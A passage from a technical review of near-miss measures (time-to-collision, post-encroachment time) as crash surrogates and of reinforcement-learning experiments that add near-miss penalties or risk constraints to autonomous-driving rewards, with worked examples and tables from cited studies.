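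Four years of daytime contain about 70,600 blocks, so if every block had three short crossings, we would expect 7.5 crashes at the intersection. (The report's text gives 17,651 blocks, which is one year's worth, but its published estimates fit the larger number.) Songchitruksa and Tarko estimated 9.6 crashes at this intersection, numbered 87909, from the crossings they filmed, and police had recorded 7.

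The table gives all 12 intersections that they modelled. They had dropped four others with too few short PETs.

| Intersection | Estimated crashes in 4 years | 90% interval | Recorded crashes, 1997–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97901 | 35.6 | 0–636 | 18 |
| 87909 | 9.6 | 0–453 | 7 |
| 97903 | 387 | 15–1,639 | 7 |
| 97905 | 0 | 0–0 | 7 |
| 87906 | 6.5 | 0–123 | 6 |
| 97911 | 0 | 0–145 | 4 |
| 87907 | 0 | 0–0 | 3 |
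| 87915 | 1.4 | 0–30 | 3 |
| 87905 | 0 | 0–183 | 1 |
| 87933 | 0.4 | 0–69 | 1 |
| 97920 | 0 | 0–0 | 1 |
| 87930 | 0 | 0–46 | 0 |

Some of these estimates are close to the recorded number of crashes, even though the method used no crash records. But five intersections with real crashes got an estimate of zero, and at four the recorded number falls outside even these very wide intervals. The zeros occur because the tail of the curve ends at a limit when ξ is negative. If that limit is below zero, the model gives a crash zero probability.

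A small error in ξ is enough to cause this. At intersection 87909, the standard error of ξ was 0.122. Raising ξ by that much, with everything else fixed, increases the 7.5 crashes in the example to about 193, and lowering it by the same amount reduces them to zero. Eight hours of film isn't enough to estimate the tail precisely. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) estimated that three to six weeks of observation would be needed to match the precision of about four years of crash counts. They also reported that seven of the twelve estimates fell within the range expected from the crash records.

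The estimate of 387 has a different cause. Traffic backed up at that intersection during peak hours, and the queued cars followed each other closely in time, which produced many short PETs. A short PET is apparently less risky in a slow queue than at speed.

Newer work often uses threshold exceedances instead of blocks. The analyst keeps every encounter closer than some threshold c and fits a curve to how far each one goes beyond it. With time-to-collision (TTC) as the measure, the chance that an encounter beyond the threshold ends in contact is

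R = (1 + ξc/σ)^(−1/ξ)

and the expected number of crashes over a long period T is

crashes = encounters beyond the threshold × R × T ÷ observation time

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) fitted such curves to simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds. At one junction, c was 0.8 s, σ was 0.21 and ξ was −0.15, so about one in 280 encounters beyond the threshold would end in a crash.

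### Near-crashes recorded in ordinary driving

Naturalistic driving studies put cameras and sensors in people's own cars to record what drivers were doing before a crash or near-crash. Researchers can then compare the causes of the two directly instead of inferring the link from a curve.

The 100-Car study followed 102 drivers in the Washington, DC, area for a year and about 2 million vehicle miles. After excluding incomplete records, *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* counted 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. *Crashing Left vs. Right* counts 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes in SHRP 2, a later American study with 3,545 participants, or only about 1.6 near-crashes per crash. Much of the difference may come from definitions, since SHRP 2 counted a single tyre leaving the roadway as a crash. Because the ratio depends so much on how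 events are counted, it can't be used to convert a policy's near-misses into expected crashes.

The causes of near-crashes and crashes match better than the ratios do. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, found a strong relationship in the 100-Car data between how often a factor contributed to near-crashes and how often it contributed to crashes. Adding near-crashes to the crash data consistently made risky factors look less risky than they were, so a factor that still stood out was probably a real danger.

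One likely reason for the bias is that both studies define a near-crash as an event requiring a quick evasive manoeuvre. A driver who is looking at a phone and never brakes either crashes or gets through without noticing. Neither outcome counts as a near-crash, so the sample contains too many drivers who reacted in time.

The match between near-crashes and crashes also varies by type of event. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* used extreme value statistics on the 100-Car data and found a severe discrepancy for rear-striking events, in which the instrumented car runs into the vehicle ahead. This is a concern for near-miss penalties because TTC penalties are most common when one car is following another.

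The severity of the event also matters. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) compared each severity grade of near-crash with real crashes and with ordinary driving, using 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes graded by hand. It concluded that near-crashes are useful for modelling high-severity and moderate-severity events, but that the most extreme crashes need more work. Those are the crashes that a safety penalty most needs to prevent.

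### Learning from crashes that did not happen

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating the Unseen* that crashes are too rare to be the only data for crash prediction, which must also learn from crashes that could have happened but did not. When crashes are rare, the relative error of an estimated crash rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of crashes, so an error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, however many uneventful trips the data also contain. Li and colleagues propose adding near-misses when a model estimates that their crash probability exceeds a threshold. They would also alter recorded scenes in simulation, for example by delaying a driver's reaction, to see which ones could have ended in a crash.

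The weak point is that the crash probability comes from the model. If the model underestimates how often drivers fail to yield, adding more near-misses will make the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Near-misses can replace crashes as data only if other evidence, such as the naturalistic studies, has already established the link between them.

Li and colleagues write that there is no agreement on which TTC signals danger, and that countless encounters below 1.5 s end safely. They consider near-miss measures reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for calculating absolute risk. A near-miss penalty needs both, because the policy learns which way to move from the ranking, and the designer needs the absolute risk to weigh danger against progress. In the van example, a hinge weight of 0.5 instead of 5 left the car almost as close as it was with no penalty.

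Statisticians have responded in two ways to the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary. Liu and colleagues estimated the threshold from the data, as the point beyond which the fitted curve stopped changing, and got values between 0.8 and 2.0 s depending on the junction and the simulation run. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) replaces the threshold with a scale, on which an encounter has intensity n if it is closer than n typical encounters in the same context. A clearance of 60 cm might then have an intensity of 200 on a fast road and 2 in a car park.

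That scale would fix the queueing problem at the Indiana intersection, since short PETs are normal in a queue. However, it doesn't determine how large a penalty should be, because it measures how unusual an event is rather than how dangerous. On a street where everyone passes cyclists too closely, a close pass would have a low intensity.

A related complaint is that these measures give the same score to skill and luck. A courier who deliberately passes a parked van at 30 cm and a driver who drifts to 30 cm while reading a message have the same clearance, so a distance penalty treats them the same. The SHRP 2 definition separates them to some extent, because a near-crash must involve an unplanned evasive manoeuvre.

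The distinction matters less, though, for a policy trained in simulation. Its 30 cm pass is skilled only because the simulator gave it the van's exact position and the van's door stayed shut. On the road, the same pass depends partly on luck, so it is reasonable to score it as a near-miss. The penalty also improves on the SHRP 2 definition by registering lucky escapes in which nobody reacted, since it uses the true positions of everything in the simulator.

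### Whether simulated traffic produces realistic close calls

All of this evidence comes from real traffic, but a near-miss penalty applies to encounters with simulated drivers. If those drivers get into different kinds of close calls than real drivers do, the policy learns to avoid the wrong situations.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presents a traffic simulator called NeuralNDE and checks it against a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A neural network trained on recorded trajectories predicts each vehicle's next move. On its own, this network produces far too many crashes, because small errors build up and its training data contain few emergencies. A second component therefore checks for conflicts. When it finds one, another network usually steers the vehicles back to safety, but with some probability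 the simulator allows the dangerous behaviour to continue.

Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per km, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ at the real roundabout, or roughly one crash every 8,000 km in both. Yan and colleagues had tuned the probability of letting a conflict go ahead to fit real crash statistics, so this match mostly confirms that the tuning worked. The simulator also reproduced the real distributions of distance and PET in near-misses, which is probably better evidence of realism because the only tuning targets they name are crash rates and crash types.

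Three years later, Liu and colleagues tried a learned traffic model without tuning it to the location. The company Inverted AI had trained the model on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Liu and colleagues simulated five hours at each of the five Leeds junctions, estimated crashes from the near-misses and compared the result with police records. They ran the same test with a standard rule-based model.

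| Basis of the estimate | Junctions within the 95% interval from police records |
|---|---|
| Learned model, near-misses, average of five runs | 5 of 5 |
| Learned model, near-misses, runs pooled | 3 of 5 |
| Rule-based model, near-misses | 0 of 5 |
| Learned model, simulated crashes | 0 of 5 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Police had recorded between one and eight crashes per junction in three years, so the intervals are wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored 5 of 5. The calculation may also contain a mistake. The formula Liu and colleagues print multiplies R by T and divides by the observation time, but it leaves out the number of encounters beyond the threshold. Their published parameters give results anywhere near their published estimates only when that number is left out, and including it would make every nonzero estimate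 many times larger.

The comparison with the rule-based model is also limited because Liu and colleagues left that model at its default settings. Calibrating it would require data from an existing junction. Earlier researchers who calibrated it to the site got usable predictions. Still, many driving policies train among rule-based vehicles with default settings, and close calls in such traffic were so irregularly clustered that the crash estimate was either invalid or zero.

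In the last row, three junctions had no simulated crashes. Another had one crash in five hours, which scales to 1,752 a year, compared with 0.67 a year in reality. A fifth had 27, which scales to 47,304 a year, compared with 2.67 in reality. Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training data with many close calls and almost no crashes, so the model learned how people get into dangerous situations and usually avoid crashing, but not how they crash.

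### When a policy learns to avoid the measure

The most serious objection to near-miss penalties is that training can break the correlation they rely on. In human traffic, short TTCs are correlated with crashes because both result from causes such as speed and inattention. An algorithm penalized for short TTCs will avoid them in whatever way is easiest, which may leave the causes of crashes in place.

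An invented fleet has 1,100 near-misses and 100 crashes. Following too closely causes all the near-misses and 60 of the crashes, and objects that the sensors miss cause the other 40. Training with a near-miss penalty cuts close following by 90%, which leaves 110 near-misses and 46 crashes, 6 from close following and 40 from missed objects. The old ratio of 11 near-misses per crash would have predicted only 10 crashes. The penalty worked, but anyone who judged the fleet by its near-misses would think it more than four times as safe as it is.

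A near-miss penalty based only on the gap ahead can also cause rear-end crashes. The policy may brake hard whenever time-to-collision (TTC) starts to fall, and the car behind may run into it.

The Leeds results show that even without this pressure, the same number of near-misses can go with very different crash rates, depending on what is driving. The learned model had a TTC distribution fairly close to that of human drivers, but at one junction its crash rate was nearly 18,000 times the real one. The rule-based model also had close calls but no crashes, because its rules keep vehicles from colliding.

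Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck's planning software in simulation by adding errors to the perceived position of a car cutting in. In 2,000 runs with ordinary random errors, the truck never hit the car. In 300 runs with errors that an algorithm chose to be dangerous, it crashed nine times and had ten near-misses with a TTC below 1.5 s. That is about one near-miss per crash, compared with 11 in the 100-Car study. Because the algorithm was designed to find crashes, this ratio is not evidence about normal driving, but it shows how much the ratio can change when the cause is a perception error.

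A good reply to the objection is that a crash can't happen unless the gap reaches zero. A policy that never let TTC fall below 1 s with anything on the road would have no crashes, regardless of why it kept that margin. The correlation can break only where the penalty's measure leaves something out or the simulator calculates it wrongly. In the invented fleet, a real object that the sensors miss is still close to the car, so a simulator that also made its sensors miss objects would penalize the policy for driving too fast to cope with those misses.

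How many crashes a near-miss measure misses depends on the measure and its threshold. In the runs by Warner and colleagues, TTC fell below 1.5 s before all nine crashes, on average 2.24 s before contact. Required deceleration rose above 7 m/s², about the most the truck could manage, in only four of them, on average 0.23 s before contact. A penalty for exceeding 7 m/s² would not have applied in the other five crashes, which the truck could still have avoided by braking.

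A designer can check for a broken correlation by testing a policy on measures left out of its reward. If a policy trained on TTC also keeps longer PETs and has fewer crashes, it has probably learned to avoid danger and not just to keep TTC high. The observational studies can't show whether the correlation holds for trained policies, because their drivers are people and the simulated drivers in Ann Arbor and Leeds are models of people.

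## Simulation experiments with and without near-miss penalties

Researchers can directly test how training with a near-miss penalty affects a driving algorithm by training two policies in the same simulator, identical except that one is penalized for near misses, and counting each policy's crashes. Records of human drivers can't show this effect, but few researchers run exactly this test. Many change the reward, the neural network and the rules for vetoing dangerous actions at once, then report one collision rate for the combined system.

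The term "dense reward" adds to the confusion, because such rewards often have nothing to do with danger. In *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios*, Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues (2020) rebuilt more than 60,000 short scenes from recordings of American highways and German roundabouts and trained policies to drive through them. Each scene ended with a reward of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The dense version added 0.1 for every tenth of the manoeuvre completed, and on the highway it subtracted 0.1 whenever the car drifted back from its target lane.

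Osiński and colleagues concluded that the dense reward was important for performing well on scenes the policy hadn't trained on. But the extra reward is for progress, so a car that squeezes into a gap with 10 cm to spare gets as much reward as one that waits for a bigger gap. The highway term is also close to potential-based shaping, which can speed up learning but adds no safety margin. The experiment supports frequent feedback in general but didn't test near-miss penalties.

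### Adding a risk term at junctions

*Balancing Progress and Safety* comes closest to the direct test. A car in CARLA has to cross a junction without traffic lights, among other vehicles and stationary obstacles. It has a front camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). At each decision, the policy picks a speed and a sideways position within the lane, and conventional software plans and follows the path. Training used seven junctions, and testing used three others in the same simulated town.

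The reward has a hierarchy. When a trip ends, only the ending counts: up to 50 for reaching the goal, −50 for leaving the road, and between −25 and −50 for a collision, depending on speed. On every other step the car receives

R = rules + progress − risk + 0.25 × style + 0.0625 × comfort

Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance it could cover at its top speed of 6 m/s. Breaking a traffic rule carries a penalty of 1. Style penalizes straying from the lane centre or from 4 m/s, and comfort penalizes jerky driving. Each level has a quarter of the weight of the level above it, but risk and progress share a level, so neither automatically takes priority.

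The risk term has two halves, each with a weight of 0.5. One half compares the car's clearance with fixed distances, 2 m lengthwise and 0.5 m sideways. The other compares it with a clearance that changes with speed. Both use the formula

penalty = [((|dx| − cx)/rx)^px + ((|dy| − cy)/ry)^py + 1]^−4

Here dx and dy are the distances between the centres of the two vehicles, cx and cy are the values at which their bodies touch, and rx and ry are the clearances the designer wants. The exponents px and py determine which direction matters more. The penalty is 1 at contact and falls to 1/16 at the desired clearance in one direction.

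For a car following another, the speed-dependent clearance assumes that the leader brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower accelerates at 6 m/s² for 0.3 s and then brakes at 4 m/s². When both cars are travelling at 4 m/s, this clearance is about 4.7 m. The table gives the sum of the two halves.

| Gap, both cars at 4 m/s | Risk penalty per step |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.89 |
| 2 m | 0.47 |
| 3 m | 0.27 |
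| 4 m | 0.09 |
| 5 m | 0.02 |

This term therefore penalizes tailgating that a time-to-collision penalty misses. Driving at 4 m/s earns a progress reward of 0.67 per step, which the risk penalty cancels at a gap of about 1.5 m. These figures assume that the code treats the sideways distance as zero when the cars are in line. In the printed formula, the sideways term is instead 16 when two cars, each 2 m wide, are in line, so the penalty is close to zero even when the bumpers touch.

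For crossing vehicles, the speed-dependent half instead uses time-to-collision (TTC), assuming that both vehicles accelerate as hard as they can. The penalty is zero at 7 s, about 0.3 at 3.5 s and 1, its maximum, at 0.7 s. If several vehicles are nearby, only the riskiest one counts.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* compares three reward functions. The first has terms only for rules and progress, the second adds style and comfort, and the third adds risk. All three include the same penalties for crashing and leaving the road. The policies trained on them use the same network, settings and number of training steps. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum the scenario allows.

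| Density | Reward | Collision | Off road | Reached goal | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rules and progress | 42.5% | 23.2% | 34.2% | 2.75 m/s |
| 0.5 | + style and comfort | 35.5% | 0.2% | 64.0% | 3.26 m/s |
| 0.5 | + risk | 19.6% | 7.3% | 73.1% | 3.47 m/s |
| 0.75 | Rules and progress | 55.6% | 17.7% | 26.6% | 2.59 m/s |
| 0.75 | + style and comfort | 53.9% | 0.1% | 45.5% | 3.13 m/s |
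| 0.75 | + risk | 30.5% | 8.9% | 60.6% | 3.11 m/s |
| 1.0 | Rules and progress | 61.9% | 16.7% | 21.2% | 2.42 m/s |
| 1.0 | + style and comfort | 62.7% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 2.91 m/s |
| 1.0 | + risk | 38.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% | 2.78 m/s |

Adding the risk term, the only difference between the second and third rewards, cut the collision rate from 35.5% to 19.6% in the lightest traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the heaviest. The 21% average drop that the paper highlights is in percentage points; relative to the starting rate, the drop is about 40%. The style and comfort terms reduced collisions much less, from 42.5% to 35.5% in the lightest traffic and almost not at all in the heaviest, though they did stop the car from leaving the road.

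In the heaviest traffic, the risk term lowered the collision rate by 23.9 percentage points but raised the share of trips that ended off the road by 12.8 points, which offset about half of the gain. *Balancing Progress and Safety* calls this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the trip. It looks less necessary because the reward function subtracts 50 for leaving the road but only 37.5 for a collision at 3 m/s, so a policy that maximized its reward would choose the slow collision. More likely, the risk term taught the car to move away from other vehicles without teaching it where the edge of the road was.

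The result is limited evidence for two reasons. The paper doesn't state how many training runs each row is based on, and two runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds can produce policies that drive quite differently. All these policies also drive badly, and even the best one crashed at one junction in five in the lightest traffic.

A policy that still crashes on a third of its trips has plenty of crashes to learn from, so the experiment doesn't test the usual argument for near-miss penalties, which is that crashes become too rare to learn from. The risk term must have helped in some other way, perhaps by marking the dangerous moment several steps before the impact. It remains unclear whether it would still help a policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips.

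### A penalty that starts half a metre away

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* contains a second comparison, which is much less favorable to near-miss penalties. The paper promotes a different method and uses a near-miss penalty as one of the baselines. Its car turns left, goes straight or turns right at a four-lane junction in Highway-Env, a lightweight simulator. Ten other cars start at 6 to 10 m/s. They look 2 s ahead and yield according to road priority, so most of them try to avoid a collision.

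The near-miss penalty depends on the distance d in metres to the nearest vehicle:

- 0 if d is above 0.5
- −(1 − d) if d is between 0.2 and 0.5
- −3 × (1 − d) if d is 0.2 or less

The rest of the reward, including the crash penalty of 50, is the same with and without the near-miss penalty. The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate how much reward the actions will bring. SAC collided on 20.4% of left turns without the near-miss penalty and 17.6% with it. The collision rate fell from 14.6% to 12.8% on straight crossings and from 12.6% to 10.6% on right turns.

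All three rates improved by two or three percentage points, but differences of this size could easily be chance because the spread was wider. With the penalty, the average over the three tasks was 13.7% ± 4.2 over five training runs (three, according to the captions under the learning curves).

The half-metre threshold probably explains why the penalty had so little effect. During training the policy chooses an action every 0.2 s, and at the reference speed of 9 m/s the car covers 1.8 m in that time. If the simulator computes the reward once per decision, a car heading for the side of another can be 1.5 m away at one step and in contact at the next, without being in the penalized range at any step. The penalty then applies to cars that skim past each other but not to most approaches that end in a crash. By contrast, the TTC term in *Balancing Progress and Safety* starts 7 s before the predicted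 impact.

### Letting training set the weight

Constrained reinforcement learning asks the designer for a limit on danger instead of a penalty weight. It keeps two totals, the expected reward J_R and the expected safety cost J_C, and looks for the policy that solves

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ b

The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that turns the constraint into a price. The algorithm alternates between two updates:

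1. With λ held fixed, improve the policy on J_R − λ × (J_C − b).
2. Adjust the price: λ ← max(0, λ + α × (J_C − b)), where α is a small step size.

The penalty weight λ rises if the policy exceeds the limit and falls if the policy stays well inside it. With λ fixed, λb is a constant that does not affect the policy, so the first update amounts to ordinary training with a penalty of weight λ. The method differs from a shaped penalty only in how it finds the weight.

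The parked van shows both the attraction and a difficulty. Suppose the designer uses the same shortfall below 1 m as before and allows an average shortfall of 0.2 m. With a starting weight of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, and with the policy fully retrained each round, the updates go like this:

| Round | Weight λ | Best margin | Shortfall | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 m | 0.58 m | 0.69 |
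| 2 | 0.69 | 0.43 m | 0.57 m | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.45 m | 0.55 m | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.00 m | 0 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.47 m | 0.53 m | 1.11 |

Within three rounds the algorithm reaches the critical weight, 1, which a designer would otherwise have had to guess. But it then keeps crossing that value, so the car alternates between leaving a full metre of clearance and leaving less than half a metre. The limit holds only as an average over rounds, and the final policy depends on where in the cycle training stops. If training stops in round 5 and the real position error is 0.3 m, the car hits about one van in 17. Smaller steps and gradual updates can reduce these jumps, but a limit on the average still permits some very close passes if others are wide.

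The junction experiment applies this method with a better measure of danger than the half-metre penalty. It predicts the other vehicles' paths at constant speed and turning rate, and the car's own path with a more detailed model that accounts for its steering and acceleration. It then enlarges the vehicles by 20 to 50% to allow for uncertainty and assigns each predicted overlap a cost that rises with the car's speed. As printed, the formula for the multiplier λ includes only the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, so λ can rise but can't fall.

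The table puts the variants from *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* side by side, averaged over the three tasks. Action correction means that the software adjusts a chosen action, in up to 50 small steps, when the estimated risk exceeds the limit. The attention network is a design that can weigh each nearby vehicle separately. "Frozen" trips are those in which the car neither crashed nor arrived within 25 s. (The paper prints an average of 15.2% collisions for the first row, but its three task rates average 15.9%.)

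| Variant | Collision | Reached goal | Frozen | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, crash penalty only | 15.9% | 82.7% | 1.5% | 9.36 m/s |
| + near-miss penalty | 13.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% | 9.56 m/s |
| Lagrange multiplier instead | 12.6% | 85.7% | 1.7% | 9.28 m/s |
| Risk limit and action correction | 7.6% | 90.7% | 1.7% | 8.93 m/s |
| Attention network, no risk limit | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.0% | 8.52 m/s |
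| Attention network, risk limit and correction | 1.6% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 8.37 m/s |

The multiplier did about as well as the fixed penalty. The 1.1-point gap is small compared with the spread of about 4 points in each figure, and the two variants also measure danger differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the weight is set. The larger gains came from giving the policy a network that handles other vehicles better, which removed almost three quarters of the collisions with no safety term beyond the crash penalty. This suggests that the plain policy's main problem was interpreting the scene, which a stricter reward can't fix.

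Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, also tested a Lagrangian baseline, which did worse. They trained policies in CARLA to choose between speeding up, slowing down, holding speed and changing lane. The tasks were two-lane driving, merging and exiting, each with an adversarial version in which cars in the next lane sometimes force their way in. Speeds were low for highway driving, with the other cars starting at 5 to 6 m/s and the trained car limited to 10 m/s (36 km/h).

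Their own method uses a safe-distance rule both to set the reward and to block unsafe actions. At each step, the car receives a reward of up to 1 for speed if its gap is large enough for it to stop should the car ahead brake at full force, and 0 otherwise. A near-miss therefore loses the car that step's reward, but no penalty is subtracted. The table shows the share of test episodes without a collision for this method, a plain policy that learns from speed and crash penalties, the Lagrangian policy, and an older method that also blocks unsafe actions and takes the best one that remains.

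| Task | Plain | Lagrangian | Older veto method | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two-lane, adversarial | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, adversarial | 62.0% | 48.7% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

The Lagrangian policy outperformed the plain one on three tasks and did worse on the other three. It also never took the exit in ordinary traffic. The highway results don't show why it was so erratic. The penalty weight may have oscillated, as in the van example, but a step size that suited one task and not another would produce similar results.

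This experiment can't settle whether a risk limit beats a shaped penalty, because none of its baselines uses a plain near-miss penalty. The researchers also retrained the system without the safe-distance reward, and again without the veto, which is software that refuses dangerous actions. In adversarial two-lane traffic, removing only the reward lowered the collision-free rate from 92.9% to 87.1%, while removing only the veto lowered it to 38.8%. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the veto. A developer who moves this policy to another simulator also moves the veto, which relies on exact positions that CARLA supplied directly.

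### Taking the crash penalty away

The experiments so far added warnings to a crash penalty. *DriveVLM-RL* instead reports an ablation that sets the crash penalty to zero and leaves only the shaped reward. The warnings in this system come from vision-language models, neural networks that relate images to text. One model compares an overhead picture of the scene with two sentences, one about a clear road and one about a collision. When a detector spots a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or animal, a second model describes the danger, and the system scores how well the camera image matches that description.

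The scores combine into a number between 0 and 1, which sets the target speed. A score of 0.3 means a target of 30% of the maximum. The car gets the most reward when it drives at the target speed, in the centre of its lane, pointing the right way and without weaving. The reward therefore encourages the car to slow down when a scene looks dangerous, but it doesn't penalise closeness itself, so a car that has stopped 10 cm from a pedestrian can still get full reward.

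The policies were trained in one CARLA town among 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. *DriveVLM-RL* reports three training runs per method, each tested on ten routes. The next table converts its published averages into counts out of 30 drives. It includes two baselines that went through the same ablation: VLM-RL, an earlier system that scores only the overhead picture, and ChatScene, whose reward mainly penalizes abrupt control.

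| Reward | Crashes, with penalty | Crashes, without | Arrivals, with penalty | Arrivals, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DriveVLM-RL* | 6 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
| VLM-RL | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| ChatScene | 18 | 16 | 12 | 14 |

Removing the penalty changed almost nothing in any of the three cases. A simple explanation is that hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, so the lost future reward had the same effect as the penalty. The results are only weak support for the claim that warnings alone can teach safe driving, because ChatScene has no warnings about danger in its reward and didn't get worse either.

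The collision counts are also small and vary a lot between runs. With the penalty, the mean and spread that *DriveVLM-RL* reports are possible only if its three runs on ten routes had zero, one and five crashes. An experiment this noisy would have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists provide a better test. In the runs without a penalty, hitting one of them carried no penalty and did not end the episode, so the shaped reward was the only reason to avoid them, apart from any speed lost in the impact. Near the end of training, 27% of episodes with the vision-language warnings included at least one such hit, compared with 33% for ChatScene and 34% for VLM-RL. Over the whole of training, the average number of hits was 476 with the warnings (with a spread of 176), 556 for ChatScene and 608 for VLM-RL.

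The advantage that *DriveVLM-RL* describes as decisive looks much smaller after adjusting for distance, because the policy with warnings drove only 865 m per episode, compared with 1,390 m for ChatScene. Per kilometre, the policy with warnings had roughly 0.32 episodes with a hit, compared with 0.24 for ChatScene and 0.33 for VLM-RL. Warnings alone did not make the car safe around pedestrians or people on two wheels, and they may not have helped at all. This result does not apply to distance penalties, which would have penalised the car directly for coming close.

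### Slower driving or better anticipation

A policy can keep its collision rate low by barely moving, as two other baselines in *DriveVLM-RL* did. One subtracts 1 for a collision and gives no other reward. In testing, its policy drove at 0.45 km/h and covered about 1.5 m per trip. The other rewards the car for being in scenes that don't resemble a written description of danger, and its policy averaged 0.36 km/h and covered 4 m. Each policy collided on only 2 of 30 drives, but neither reached any of its destinations.

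Adding the risk term in *Balancing Progress and Safety* raised mean speed by 6% in the lightest traffic, left it level in medium traffic and lowered it by 4% in the heaviest. No trips ran out of time, and the car got further along its route on average before anything went wrong. After accounting for that extra distance, collisions per full route length fell by about half at every traffic density.

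Average speed could still hide a slower approach to the junction, since a car that crashes never reaches the open road beyond it, where it could speed up. But a driver who anticipates danger would also brake before a junction and then carry on.

In the intersection experiment, slower driving explains only part of the drop in collisions. On left turns, the full method reduced collisions from 20.4% to 2.8%, but mean speed also fell from 12.3 m/s (44 km/h) with the plain policy to 8.5 m/s, so some of the improvement came from no longer speeding. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* suggests that the baselines rushed left turns to escape the negative rewards that built up at every step. The same incentive can lead a blocked car to crash rather than wait. When going straight or turning right, the full method was slightly faster than plain SAC and still had far fewer collisions,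 so slower driving can't explain the improvement there. The near-miss penalty alone barely changed the average speed.

*DriveVLM-RL* also varied the traffic in its training town, which shows when the cars slow down. The table gives mean speed and the number of crashes in 30 drives.

| Reward | No traffic | 20 vehicles | 40 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DriveVLM-RL* | 16.4 km/h, 0 | 14.5 km/h, 6 | 10.7 km/h, 9 |
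| VLM-RL | 17.9 km/h, 0 | 14.4 km/h, 3 | 11.5 km/h, 15 |
| ChatScene | 15.7 km/h, 3 | 14.8 km/h, 18 | 14.7 km/h, 24 |

ChatScene's policy barely slowed as traffic increased, and it crashed on 24 of 30 drives in the heaviest traffic. The two policies whose target speed depends on the scene drove faster than ChatScene's on empty streets and slower on crowded ones, which is a basic form of anticipation. Two policies that slowed by about the same amount had 9 and 15 crashes in the heaviest traffic, but with so few drives the difference could be chance.

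None of these experiments reports how close the cars came to the vehicles they missed. This is a strange omission in tests of a near-miss penalty, and it matters for how the policies perform outside the training simulator. A policy can halve its crashes by judging gaps better and still pass at 40 cm whenever the simulator allows it. In the van example, 40 cm was far too close once the position error grew.

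## Experiments that move a policy to a different simulated world

In those tests of near-miss penalties, the car's physics and the style of traffic stayed the same between training and testing. Moving the policy to a different simulated world is a harder test that still puts nobody at risk. Researchers can change the street layout, the car's response to its controls, the behaviour of other drivers or the camera images, and see which change worsens the policy's driving the most.

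Most transfer experiments test a single policy in a new simulated world or compare it with a policy that imitates human drivers. They show how a policy fails in the new world, but not how much a near-miss penalty would have helped, because researchers rarely test two policies that differ only in that penalty.

### A dense reward in a new town

Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the test with two policies. They trained in CARLA's Town10HD, at night in heavy rain and fog, and then adapted the policy to another town, Town02. Their dense reward combines safety, progress, comfort and a preference for scenes the policy can interpret with high confidence. The safety term penalizes getting close to other road users, drifting out of lane and breaking traffic rules. They compared this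 dense reward with an event-only reward.

The researchers also removed other parts of the system one at a time. The transfer step trains the policy to make similar choices, attend to the same road users and be equally confident in both towns. Meta-training prepares it to adapt from a few examples. The critic ensemble is a group of networks that estimate future reward, and differences between their estimates signal an unfamiliar situation.

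| Version | Lane error | Collisions per km | Driving score in Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.65 | 0.006 | 214.3 |
| Event-only reward | 0.74 | 0.009 | 195.9 |
| No transfer step | 0.65 | 0.006 | 194.1 |
| No meta-training | 0.65 | 0.006 | 200.8 |
| No critic ensemble | 0.68 | 0.009 | 208.1 |

With the event-only reward instead of the dense one, the policy crashed 50% more often and scored about 9% lower in the new town, Town02. Removing the transfer step lowered the score slightly more, so the dense reward explains only part of the result.

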